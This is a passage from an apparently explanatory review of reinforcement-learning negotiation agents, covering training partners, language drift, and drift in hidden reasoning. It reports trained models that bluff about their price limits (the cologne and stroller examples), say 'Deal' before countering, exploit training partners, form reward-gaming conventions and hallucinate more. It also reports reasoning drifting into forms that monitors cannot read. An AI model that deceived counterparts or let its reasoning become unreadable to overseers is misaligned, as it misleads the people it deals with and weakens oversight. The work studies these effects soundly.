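Another habit was more clearly connected to the training partner. The version with RL and rollouts sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, and the other person rarely bargains further. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that an offer beginning with "I agree" is likely to succeed. The tactic exploits a statistical pattern in the simulated partner's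 replies, and it claims agreement where there is none.

### Teaching a model to compromise

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) blamed the walkaways on the training partner. About 80% of the human dialogues in Deal or No Deal end in agreement, so a model that imitates them tends to agree to almost anything. In one of their examples, the frozen partner accepts two books that are worth nothing to it and gives up a hat worth 7 of its 10 points. A model that practises against such a partner gains nothing by making concessions. When two models trained this way negotiated with each other, each kept repeating its demands without looking for a compromise.

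Chawla and colleagues kept the small recurrent networks of 2017 and tried two remedies. One was to change the reward, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe how people respond to unequal outcomes. If the model scores x and its partner scores y, the reward is

x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y)

The constant a sets the penalty for falling behind the partner, and b the penalty for getting ahead. Both are zero for a selfish model and 0.75 for the fair model in this study. A deal that gives the model 8 points and its partner 4 is worth 8 to a selfish model but only 5 to the fair one. An even split of 6 points each is worth 6 to either model, so it is the better deal for the fair one.

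The other remedy was to change the partner. Chawla and colleagues first trained a selfish and a fair model against the imitation model. They then froze these two and used them as partners to train four more models. Any practice negotiation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and earned zero. Each of the six models then negotiated with about 100 people.

| Reward | Training partner | Model's points | Person's points | Walkaways |
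|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair model | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish model | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair model | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish model | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

For models with a selfish reward, practising against a selfish partner instead of the imitation model cut the walkaway rate by about half. Holding out against a stubborn partner often earned nothing, so the model had to find offers that the partner would accept. In one conversation with a person who valued only the book, the model gave up the book, kept the ball and two of the three hats, and scored 7 while the person scored 10. Practising against a fair partner didn't help, probably because a fair partner is easy to exploit. In tests between models, selfish models that had met little resistance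 in training did exploit fair ones.

Training with the stubborn partner mainly benefited the people who negotiated with the model. Their average score rose from 4.70 to 6.18, while the model's own rose only from 5.58 to 5.90. The differences between the six models' own scores were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that a tougher partner raised the model's score.

The fair reward reduced walkaways whichever partner the model trained with. People were also more satisfied with the fair models and liked them more. When they reached a deal, the selfish models scored 6.79 points against the fair models' 6.28, but they lost this advantage because more of their negotiations failed.

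Chawla and colleagues suggest that the best negotiator would train with a variety of partners and learn to adapt to each. They tried to build one, but training became unstable when the partner was not fixed.

### A buyer trained against its own starting point

A large pretrained model begins RL with fluent English, but its practice partner can be just as quick to concede. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as a buyer, using an untrained copy of the same model as the seller. Each turn consisted of private reasoning, a message and a formal offer, and the other party saw only the message and the offer. Software blocked any seller reply that went below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit from such mistakes.

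As before, the buyer's reward was (b − p) / |b − s| for a deal and −1 for an offer above its budget. The researchers used no supervised training and set the KL penalty to zero, so the objective did not penalize the buyer for departing from its original language. Each of the 60 updates used 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products, and each negotiation lasted at most six rounds.

Liu and colleagues describe four phases in the buyer's development:

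- In updates 0 to 12, the buyer stopped opening close to its budget and learned to make much lower first offers.
- In updates 12 to 20, its first offers became so low that talks often failed, and the deal rate reached its lowest point.
- In updates 20 to 30, it raised its first offers slightly and the deal rate recovered.
- In updates 30 to 60, its first offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed near 90%.

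Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion, meaning that the buyer had learned to talk the seller into accepting prices that would earlier have ended the negotiation. The curves are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the buyer may instead have learned which sequence of prices this particular seller would accept. They did not run a test that sent the same offers with neutral wording, which could have separated the two explanations.

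The trained buyer's average reward was 0.77 on 128 products it had not seen in training, up from 0.01 before training. The best untrained model in the comparison, GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting, reached 0.40. Both reached a deal in about 92% of their negotiations, so the difference came almost entirely from price. The trained buyer captured 84% of the surplus in its deals, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. Its offers above budget also fell from 10.35% to 0.10%.

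These negotiations were all against the seller it had trained with. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41 and its deal rate to 75%. It still did better than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer against the same seller, which earned 0.18. (The published table also gives 0.41 as the trained buyer's surplus share in completed deals. With a quarter of negotiations ending in no deal, the two figures cannot both be right, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.)

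The trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41 partly because the harder seller was a better opponent. GPT-5.4 had trained against neither seller, and its reward as a buyer fell by an even larger proportion, from 0.40 to 0.18. The deal rates are stronger evidence that the trained buyer had learned to exploit one seller. Its rate fell by 17 percentage points with the harder seller, while GPT-5.4 still closed about 91% of negotiations, almost the same as before. As in 2017, hard bargaining led to fewer deals when the partner was less willing to give in.

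Liu and colleagues also told the original seller model to behave in three difficult ways. The trained buyer earned 0.70 from a seller that begged for a higher price, 0.50 from one that insulted it and 0.12 from one that refused almost every offer. It outperformed every untrained buyer in all three cases. These tests changed the seller's instructions but not the underlying model, so they are weaker evidence of how the buyer would do against new partners than the test with GPT-5.4. The study had no human sellers, and the gains of 2017 disappeared in negotiations with people.

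### Two negotiations over a bottle of cologne

Liu and colleagues use two negotiations over the same men's cologne, listed at $70, to illustrate the effect of training. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so a deal would create a surplus of $32.76.

| | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | $50, then $56 | $10, then $25, then $30 |
| Claim about its limit | $56 is "my max budget" | At $30, "I can go no higher" |
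| True limit | $56 | $56 |
| Final price | $56 | $30 |
| Buyer's surplus share | 0 | 0.79 |

The untrained buyer truthfully stated its limit, and the seller accepted that price at once, leaving the buyer with none of the surplus. The buyer's opening offer of $50 was also weak, since it would have given the buyer a share of only 0.18. In its private reasoning, the buyer mistakenly treated the seller's demand for $60 as within its budget of $56.

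The trained buyer said that it could go no higher than $30, although its budget was $56. In its private reasoning for the same turn, it noted that the seller's latest price of $35 was still within budget, then chose $30 as a "strong pressure point". The claim was a bluff about its own limit, whether or not such a bluff counts as dishonest. Liu and colleagues present it as an example of persuasion and describe its effect as "tactical finality".

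Accepting $35 would have earned the buyer a reward of 0.64, while the deal at $30 earned it 0.79. The extra 0.15 did not depend on whether the buyer's claim was true.

The model could already use this tactic before RL. In the same conversation, the untrained seller said that it could not go below $30, although any price above $23.24 would have been profitable. The buyer's instructions also contained a sample message that claims a tight budget and offers $10 for an apple, and the trained buyer opened with the same claim and price. Training only had to make such bluffs more common. Liu and colleagues did not count bluffs before and after training, so it is unclear how much more common they became.

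### A seller trained against a harder buyer

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues later trained a seller against frozen copies of the trained buyer. They wanted an opponent that already protected its own share of the surplus and would walk away from a poor deal. The seller started from the same untrained Qwen3 model as before.

The seller had one item and three possible buyers, each in a separate private conversation. One buyer's budget was 40 to 55% of the list price, another's 65 to 80% and the third's 100 to 115%. The seller didn't know which was which. Every buyer had to open at 25 to 30% of the list price, so the opening offers revealed almost nothing about their budgets. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer. For a sale at price p, with a cost s and a list price L, its reward was

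reward = (p − s) / (L − s)

The maximum was 1. Failing to sell earned zero, and offering to sell below cost earned −1.

The seller first learned not to make offers below its own cost. About a quarter of its negotiations ended with such an offer at the start, but almost none did after 12 updates. It then learned to close more deals, though mostly at prices near its cost. It began to identify the richest buyer and hold out for a high price only after about 30 updates. An untrained partner would probably have conceded sooner.

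One published negotiation, over a stroller organiser with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75, shows the tactic the seller had learned. It told one buyer that it could not accept less than the list price, and told another, "I cannot go below $34.99." Two of the buyers never raised their opening offers. The third, with a budget of $38.37, raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted for a reward of 0.85. Before training, the model had negotiated with only one buyer for the same product and sold it for $19, earning a reward of about 0.015.

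The seller's claim that $34.99 was its minimum was false, since it accepted less a few messages later and would have made a profit at $19. Besides pushing up the price, the claim helped the seller find the richest buyer, because only buyers with money to spend can raise their offers in response to a firm demand. An honest seller could get the same information by quoting a high price without calling it a minimum, but the reward did not favour this approach.

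Against the buyers it had trained with, the seller earned an average of 0.58, while the best untrained model, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, earned 0.12. The trained seller made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer. GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers in each negotiation but made only 38% of its deals with the richest.

The researchers then tested the seller with five buyers, nine messages, a different spread of budgets and no restriction on opening offers. It earned a reward of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.1. The gap narrowed partly because the opening offers were now informative. The richest buyer made the highest opening offer 64% of the time. The trained seller again gave up deals for better prices. It closed 71% of its negotiations and captured 77% of the available surplus in those deals, while GPT-5.1 closed 95% and captured 42%.

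This is only a modest test of how well the tactics transfer, because the buyers came from three points in a single training run and the seller had practised against one of them. The April study changed the partner more by switching to GPT-5.4.

### When both parties learn

Wang and colleagues compared all three kinds of partner directly in August 2026. They trained Qwen-3.5 models to play Deal or No Deal against a frozen Qwen-3.5 model of the same size, a stronger fixed model (DeepSeek V4 Pro), or a second model that was also learning. In the last case, each model had its own reward and parameters, and updated only on the words it had written. The table gives the deal rates for models with 9 billion parameters. None of them trained against GLM-5.2, another leading model.

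| Training partner | With training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen-3.5 | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| Learning partner (model 1) | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| Learning partner (model 2) | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The model trained against a frozen Qwen did 30 percentage points worse when it negotiated with DeepSeek. The drop was larger for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose deal rate fell from 86.5% with the frozen partner to 43.1% with GLM-5.2 and 17.9% with a copy of itself.

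The larger model trained against DeepSeek did slightly better with GLM-5.2 than with DeepSeek, so its skills carried over to another strong model. Its deal rate collapsed only when it faced a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it had exploited its training partner's habits. The deal rate may also have collapsed simply because both sides bargained hard. In 2023, Chawla and colleagues saw the same kind of deadlock between two selfish models.

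A model can also reach a high deal rate by giving too much away. Its average result per negotiation is its deal rate multiplied by the share of the total value it kept in its deals. Against GLM-5.2, this was 0.29 for the model trained with the frozen Qwen, 0.52 for the one trained with DeepSeek, and 0.56 and 0.63 for the two that learned together. Most of the improvement over training with the frozen Qwen therefore came from practising against a stronger partner, and letting the partner learn added a smaller gain.

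The two models that learned together reached agreement in 97.4% of their negotiations with each other, but each did so only about 71% of the time with a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to conventions the pair had developed, similar to but less extreme than the private codes that learning partners can invent.

The same study covered a sales task in which a model phones customers about cars and tries to get permission to contact them on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The models first learned to imitate about 50,000 real sales calls through supervised training. In testing, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, each of whom received three calls. The 9-billion-parameter imitation model succeeded at least once with 62.8% of them. RL training with a frozen customer model raised this to 78.8%, compared with 84.6% when DeepSeek played the customer and 89.6% when the customer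 model was also learning.

Training with a mixture of three fixed strong models, including DeepSeek, produced only 64.2%, barely better than imitation, so variety alone did not solve the problem of fixed partners. Wang and colleagues suspect that what the model learned from one customer interfered with what it learned from another.

The learning customer in this task had its own reward, which it earned by behaving realistically, as judged by DeepSeek, rather than by refusing the sale. When the researchers instead gave both models one shared reward, the two settled into patterns that raised the reward without improving real sales, and the success rate fell to 38.0%.

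The choice of partner also affected how often the sales model made false claims. GPT-5.5 checked the sales model's statements against the customer information in that model's briefing and found a hallucination rate of 2.5% after imitation. The rate rose to 13.5% after RL with the frozen customer, 9.9% with DeepSeek and 8.5% with the learning customer. The order was different for the models with 4 billion parameters, where the rate was 10.3% after imitation, 9.7% with the frozen customer, 25.5% with DeepSeek and 28.6% with the learning customer. No kind of partner gave the lowest rate at both sizes, and the partner that produced the most sales at the smaller size also produced the most false claims.

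Even with pretrained models, training can still become unstable when both parties learn freely. Wang and colleagues needed two measures to keep it stable. In 30% of cases, one of the models faced an earlier version of its partner, and the customer model was updated half as often as the sales model and with a lower learning rate. When they removed both measures, the sales model's reward began to fall after about 25 updates and did not recover, and its messages became repetitive templates.

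## Loss of fluency and of shared meaning

The sales model's repetitive templates are a mild form of language drift. Most controlled experiments on drift date from 2017 to 2021 and used small networks that are now obsolete. Large pretrained models usually write their messages in good English, but some drift in the private reasoning they write before they answer.

### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. When describing a picture, one of their models wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. In a milder form, the model drops words that the task doesn't require. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, give an example from earlier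 work in which "Is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?"

In semantic drift, words change their meaning. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained a model that came to write "punk" instead of "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences whose correct English contained "child", although nothing in its training text linked the two words.

In pragmatic drift, a message conveys something to the model's partner that a person would not take from it, though its grammar and dictionary meaning can stay intact. For example, one negotiator wrote "Deal" and then made a counter-offer.

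In a tactical change, by contrast, the words keep their ordinary meanings. This is true even of a bluff, because "I can go no higher" puts pressure on the seller only if the seller takes it literally. If two models trained together both came to treat the phrase as an invitation to keep haggling, its meaning would have drifted.

A change of tactics can raise perplexity as much as drift does. Suppose that at some point in a negotiation people reply "deal" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and count each reply as one token. A model with these same probabilities has a perplexity of 1.65 on the human replies. If RL turns it into a harder bargainer that says "deal" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time, its perplexity rises to about 3.8, though its English is still perfect. If RL instead keeps the original ratio of "deal" to "no" but replaces 56% of the model's replies with gibberish,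 each human reply has 0.44 times its former probability, and the perplexity is 1.65 / 0.44, again about 3.8.

Researchers can also measure fluency by having a fixed language model score the text that the trained model writes. This catches broken grammar without penalising a firm refusal in good English, but it misses semantic drift, because a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning scores well.

### The Facebook chatbots of 2017

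The best-known case of drift comes from early work on Deal or No Deal, when Facebook researchers let both negotiating models learn at the same time. In one exchange, a bot that the press called Bob wrote "I can can I I everything else". The other, Alice, answered "Balls have zero to me to me" and kept repeating the last two words.

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told a reporter that "there was no reward to sticking to English language," according to the fact-checking site Snopes. Batra compared the result to a shorthand in which saying "the" five times means wanting five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates a similar line as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The translation is plausible, but neither Batra nor Kahn offers a test of it, such as checking whether the number of repetitions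 predicted how the models divided the items.

The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they stopped these runs and switched to training against a frozen partner, with supervised updates interleaved. Lewis and colleagues described both the problem and the frozen partner in Facebook's announcement of the project on 14 June 2017. Alarmed press coverage followed more than six weeks later. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". A round-up in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) includes the Sun's question "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian broadcaster's "artificial intelligence emergency". The press had reported a change of training method, which Facebook had already published, as an emergency shutdown. Mike Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't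 been shut down."

Kahn writes that the bots arrived at their code because it was the most efficient way to negotiate. In Batra's explanation, nothing rewarded the bots for using English, so their language could change without becoming more efficient. A message that repeats "to me" eight times is also poor evidence of efficiency.

Similar headlines appeared in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted about wanting private channels. Kahn points out that these models were no longer in training, so no reward could have taught them a code on the site. They were more likely imitating human text, which includes science fiction about secretive robots and, as Batra noted, news stories about his experiment.

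### Testing the argument for drift

Batra's remark is the core of a general argument:

- The reward depends on the outcome and ignores the wording.
- Many different wordings can produce the same outcome.
- A partner that is also learning can adapt to any of these wordings.
- Nothing therefore holds the language in place, and it will drift.

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) expresses the argument as a small signalling game. One model, the instructor, sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". Another model, the executor, reads the message and pushes a button. Both earn a reward R(o, a), which depends on the shape o and the button a but not on the message.

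Most negotiation rewards depend only on the briefing and the final deal. Some include other terms, such as the penalty for a broken message format in the study by Liu and colleagues or the bonus for natural wording in *GameTalk*.

Many codes can earn the same reward. In the button game, the pair does equally well if both models swap the meanings of "push red" and "push blue". With ten situations and ten messages, there would be 10! (about 3.6 million) equally good codes, and only one of them would be English. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) reports that most languages invented by models in a question-and-answer game earned nearly perfect rewards but were not interpretable.

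The claim about the partner is the weakest of the three premises, because it depends on how the researchers set up the training. Suppose the partner responds sensibly only to ordinary language, as a person does. A seller who reads "balls zero to me to me" will ask what that means or leave, and the buyer earns less. Wording is still not part of the reward formula, but it affects the reward through the partner's reaction. With such a partner, the argument is no reason to expect broken grammar or private word meanings. A model could still learn to say "Deal" misleadingly, because that deception relies on the word's ordinary meaning.

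A frozen network only approximates this partner. It replies to any string of words, and an odd string may happen to draw a concession, so experiments are needed to determine whether freezing works.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. If English and a private code earn the same reward, the average policy-gradient update favours neither. Each update uses a small sample of dialogues, so the language can drift by chance, but it will change systematically only if something favours the change.

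The button game shows when such a push exists. Let i be the probability that the instructor sends the ordinary message for the right button, and e the probability that the executor takes a message in its ordinary sense. The pair succeeds if both follow ordinary usage or both reverse it:

P(success) = i × e + (1 − i)(1 − e)

The slope of this expression is 2e − 1 with respect to i, and 2i − 1 with respect to e. Gradient ascent therefore moves each model towards ordinary usage only if the other already follows it more than half the time. The two slopes add up to 2(i + e − 1), so i + e − 1 moves further from zero during training. Both models end up with ordinary meanings if it starts positive, and with the reversed code if it starts negative.

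Suppose the executor has learned ordinary usage fairly well, with e = 0.7, while the untrained instructor happens to start at i = 0.2. The sum is 0.9, which is below 1, so the executor unlearns that usage to match the instructor, and "push red" comes to mean the blue button. If the instructor had started at 0.4, the sum would have been 1.1 and the two would have settled on the ordinary meaning.

Two models that both start with mostly ordinary usage can never swap meanings in this game, and training for success makes their usage more ordinary. Lu and colleagues saw this happen in a slightly larger game, where the message names five properties of an object. Their pretrained models used about 65% of the words correctly at the start, and training for success alone raised that figure. But task success rose more, so some of the gain came from wrong words that the partner had learned to interpret.

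Imitation before RL thus protects against drift, and the argument for drift is overstated. Drift needs a weak point, such as a word the model has barely learned, a part of the sentence that does not affect the outcome, or a misreading that earns more reward than the correct reading.

### Several tasks with one vocabulary

Jacob and colleagues found that misreading an order could help a model win at MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies. An instructor model chose among the 500 most common orders that people had written for the game, such as "attack with dragon", and an executor model carried them out. The orders were fixed strings, so training could change their meaning but not their grammar. Both models first imitated 5,392 human games and then learned from wins and losses. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen in this game, so an executor that misread "swordman"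 as "spearman" won more often, and RL shifted the word's meaning towards "spearman".

As a remedy, they tested training one executor with several instructors, each playing a version of the game with different rules. A private meaning that helps in one version may hurt in another. They proved that this removes semantic drift completely in the button game. The second task reverses which shape calls for which button, so two instructors that start with the same departures from ordinary usage push the executor in opposite directions, and their effects cancel. An executor that begins with e above one half then moves to fully ordinary usage, wherever the instructors start.

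Multitask training helped less in MiniRTS. The imitation models won 30.3% of games against scripted opponents. Joint RL raised this to 65.7% when training used only the original rules (single-task) and to 76.5% when it used three versions of the rules (multitask). To test for private meanings, the researchers gave each executor orders from an instructor that had only imitated people. The single-task executor won 48.4% of these games, and the multitask executor won 60.7%.

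Most of that gap reflects the amount of practice, since the multitask executor had played three times as many games in total. When the single-task executor had three times the training, it won 59.2%. In three similar tests with unfamiliar instructors and rules, the multitask executor still beat a single-task executor with equal total practice by 2.4 to 4.2 points. Training on a variety of tasks appears to help the vocabulary somewhat, but it requires designing and running the additional tasks.

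### The translation game

In a negotiation, it is hard to establish what a garbled message was supposed to mean. Lee and colleagues therefore studied drift in a task where the intended meaning is always known. One model translates a French sentence into English, and another translates that English into German. REINFORCE updates the French-to-English model, using a reward equal to the log probability that its partner gives to the correct German sentence, with no term for the quality of the English. The partner learns from the correct German translations.

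Both models had already learned translation from a collection of talks. The game used captions of 30,000 pictures, with each caption in all three languages. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much of a translation's wording matches a human translation. A fall in the English score is a sign of drift.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
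| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both learn, with language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with both rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without constraints, the German score rose by about 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. A caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by several more copies of "table". The German translator still produced the German for "older man", though it turned the jacket into a shirt. The model dropped function words and full stops especially often, probably because they carry little information that is useful for translating into German. Its messages also grew so long that the researchers capped them at the length of the French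 sentence, so here too the private language was less efficient than English.

The language-model reward adds the log probability of the English message under a separate model trained on ordinary text. It repaired much of the grammar but also favoured very common words and stray quotation marks. Models trained with this reward alone produced messages that were slightly more probable under the language model, but matched the correct English less well, than those from models trained with both rewards.

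The image reward comes from a network that scores how well a message matches the picture. Alone, it did little to improve the English, but combined with the language-model reward it gave the best results, and Lee and colleagues saw no cases like "punk" in the combined version. It needs a picture for every training message, which limits its use in bargaining, since a photograph can show that a jacket is black but not what "I could stretch to $35" means.

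Both rewards improved the German as well as the English, so a higher score did not require drift. With about 20,000 possible word pieces at each step, random exploration led the unconstrained pair to a code that worked less well than English for translation into German. Freezing the English translator avoided drift completely but lowered the German score by 2 to 5.5 points compared with letting it learn.

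### Returning to imitation during training

Lu and colleagues used the translation game to measure the downside of mixing supervised updates into training, a method also used in the 2017 negotiation work. They passed gradients directly from the German translator to the English one instead of using a policy gradient. The English still drifted, so noisy credit assignment is not the only cause of drift. The German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2.

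With a light weight on supervised training, the German score improved by 11.8 points, but the language still drifted. Heavier weights stopped the drift, but the heaviest scored 3.6 points lower on German than the best alternative. The supervised examples came from talks, while the game used picture captions, so each supervised update pulled the model towards a slightly different kind of text. A negotiation model with few human examples, or with examples from another kind of bargaining, would face the same conflict.

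The best alternative was seeded iterated learning, a method that returns to imitation without going back to the human data. It repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current model, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher for a while on task success.
3. Let the teacher write messages for many examples.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages, and start again.

The short imitation stage filters out oddities in the teacher's language. With limited training, the student learns the teacher's regular patterns first, and most of those are still English. Over the whole training run, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score stayed at its starting level.

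Lu and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. After most imitation stages, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. Students that copied the teacher's full probabilities for longer picked up more of its drift. When the researchers stopped the cycle partway and continued with ordinary training, the English score dropped sharply while the German kept improving, so the cycle has to continue for as long as the model is trained on the reward.

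It adds an imitation stage to every cycle and needs some tuning, because a teacher that trains too long drifts before the student copies it. It also improved fluency more than meaning. The negative log-likelihood of the English, which is lower when a language model gives the text a higher probability, fell by 11%. But a network that matched sentences to pictures did no better with the English than before, and rare words still caused errors.

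### What people understand

Translation scores compare a message with a human reference. Lazaridou and colleagues tested drift more directly, by asking people to act on the messages. Their speaker model saw two cartoon scenes and described one of them, and a listener had to pick the right scene. Guessing would succeed half the time. The speaker and a listener model learned together, and people then took the listener's place. On the harder pairs of pictures the results were as follows:

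| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| RL from scratch, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Imitation of human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Imitation, then RL | 82% | 62% |
| Imitation, then RL with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| RL mixed with supervised training | 94% | 71% |

The pair that learned from scratch did best with each other but no better than chance with people. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to grammar. The average log probability of a message under a fixed language model was −442 after RL without the penalty and −11.75 with it, close to the imitation model's −8.63. But people still understood the penalised speaker less often than the speaker trained without RL, even though its messages were nearly as fluent.

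The researchers also trained speakers with a frozen listener, which had learned from human captions. For the speaker trained with the KL penalty, this raised success with people from 69% to 75%. For the speaker with mixed training, it made little difference, changing success from 71% to 68%. The two speakers succeeded 81% and 80% of the time with the frozen listener, so some descriptions worked with the listener but not with people. Training with a frozen listener reduces drift but does not replace testing with people.

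The clearest evidence of pragmatic drift comes from a version in which the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so RL could not make its captions ungrammatical or false. When RL updated only the part that chose the caption, the listener model identified the picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When RL also updated how both models processed the images, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

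In one of these games the speaker chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the listener model picked the right one. The speaker and listener had settled on some additional meaning, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture. The four-point fall with people is modest, but a KL penalty, a grammar check or a fact check would not reveal this kind of drift, because the sentence is ordinary English and true. Testing with an unfamiliar partner can reveal it. Such conventions may be one reason the negotiators that learned together in Wang and colleagues' study reached fewer deals with copies of themselves.

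### Pretrained models

The models in these experiments knew little English beyond their task data, whereas Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning as Conversation*, started from pretrained transformers. They trained a teaching bot to convey the content of a passage to a frozen student bot. They expected RL alone to produce ungrammatical sentences, so every version they compared mixed in supervised training. People rated readability from 1 to 3. After RL with a reward for both coverage and coherence, the ratings went from 2.79 to 2.88 for encyclopedia passages, from 2.67 to 2.71 for news, and from 2.55 to 2.53 for research abstracts.

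When the bot was rewarded only for coherence, readability fell to 2.48 for news and 2.26 for abstracts. Mixing in human dialogues did not keep the language readable when the reward was badly chosen. Cai and colleagues think that this reward led the bot to paraphrase too freely, which introduced grammatical and factual errors.

By 2026, some negotiators lacked these protections. One was the buyer trained by Liu and colleagues, whose published messages are still ordinary English. It trained briefly against a frozen seller, and it began with far more practice in English than any 2017 model. In terms of the button game, both parties started close to fully ordinary usage, where training for success is unlikely to change what words mean.

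### Drift in hidden reasoning

Many current models write private reasoning before they send a message. A negotiation partner never reads this reasoning, so freezing the partner does not protect it from drift. During training, only the model itself reads it, and the model changes with every update. The reasoning can therefore drift into a form that suits the model, as messages can when both parties learn, even while the messages to the partner stay in plain English.

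*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model whose reasoning became hard to read during RL. The company trained the model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and logic problems, with no supervised stage beforehand. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning appeared between two markers, but not on how the reasoning was worded. The share of problems the model solved on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model having learned both languages, so a bilingual reader might still follow much of it.

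R1-Zero had a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, about 25 times over the run. After each replacement, the penalty measured drift only from the new reference, so it limited how fast the model changed but not how far it drifted in total.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with supervised training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for language consistency:

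consistency = words in the target language / all words

The score is the share of words in the reasoning that are English, so 180 English words out of 200 would score 0.9. Using this score made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance, whereas protecting English in the translation game had improved the result. The formula does not check that the words make sense, so a string of unrelated English words would earn the full score.

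Similar strings have appeared in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, a model trained heavily with RL. One contributor to the online discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about how models reason, quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and compares it to language drift. The contributor doubts that o3 learned to write this way because it was more expressive than English, since the phrase repeats a word for no apparent reason. Other researchers suspect that the odd words help the model in some indirect way. Deleting them and checking whether accuracy falls would be only a rough test, because the edited text would be unfamiliar to the model.

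It is not clear how common the problem is. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and another Chinese model, QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Anthropic's Claude models were notably easier to read. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* ran the same code on R1 through a different hosting company and found an average illegibility score of 2.30 instead of 4.30. No example scored above 5, while 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. Both companies apparently ran the model at the same numerical precision. Some of the illegible text may therefore have come from how a company served the model and not from its training. The rerun covers only R1, so it does not explain the language mixing that DeepSeek saw in R1-Zero.

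Text can also be legible to one reader but not to another. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue that researchers should test whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning, because weaker models often have to monitor or learn from it.

Readable reasoning can help distinguish a negotiating model's bluffs from its mistakes. When Liu and colleagues' buyer bluffed about the most it could pay for the cologne, it wrote in its private reasoning that a higher price was within its budget. If that reasoning had drifted into a private shorthand, readers could still have seen the false claim in the transcript, but it would have been much harder to show that the model had used the correct figure and chosen to misstate it.

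## Whether training for better deals makes a model less honest

Few transcripts show a deliberate bluff as clearly as the one from the cologne negotiation. Whether RL makes negotiators less honest depends on which statements an experiment counts as dishonest, and researchers have used quite different criteria.

### Kinds of dishonest speech

Besides falsehoods, which contradict the speaker's own briefing, and bluffs, which mislead the other side about the speaker's position, there are three other cases to tell apart:

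- A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, adds that it must aim to disadvantage the listener, which excludes jokes and kind untruths.
- A misleading true statement creates a false impression with accurate words.
- Withheld information is a relevant fact that the speaker keeps back.

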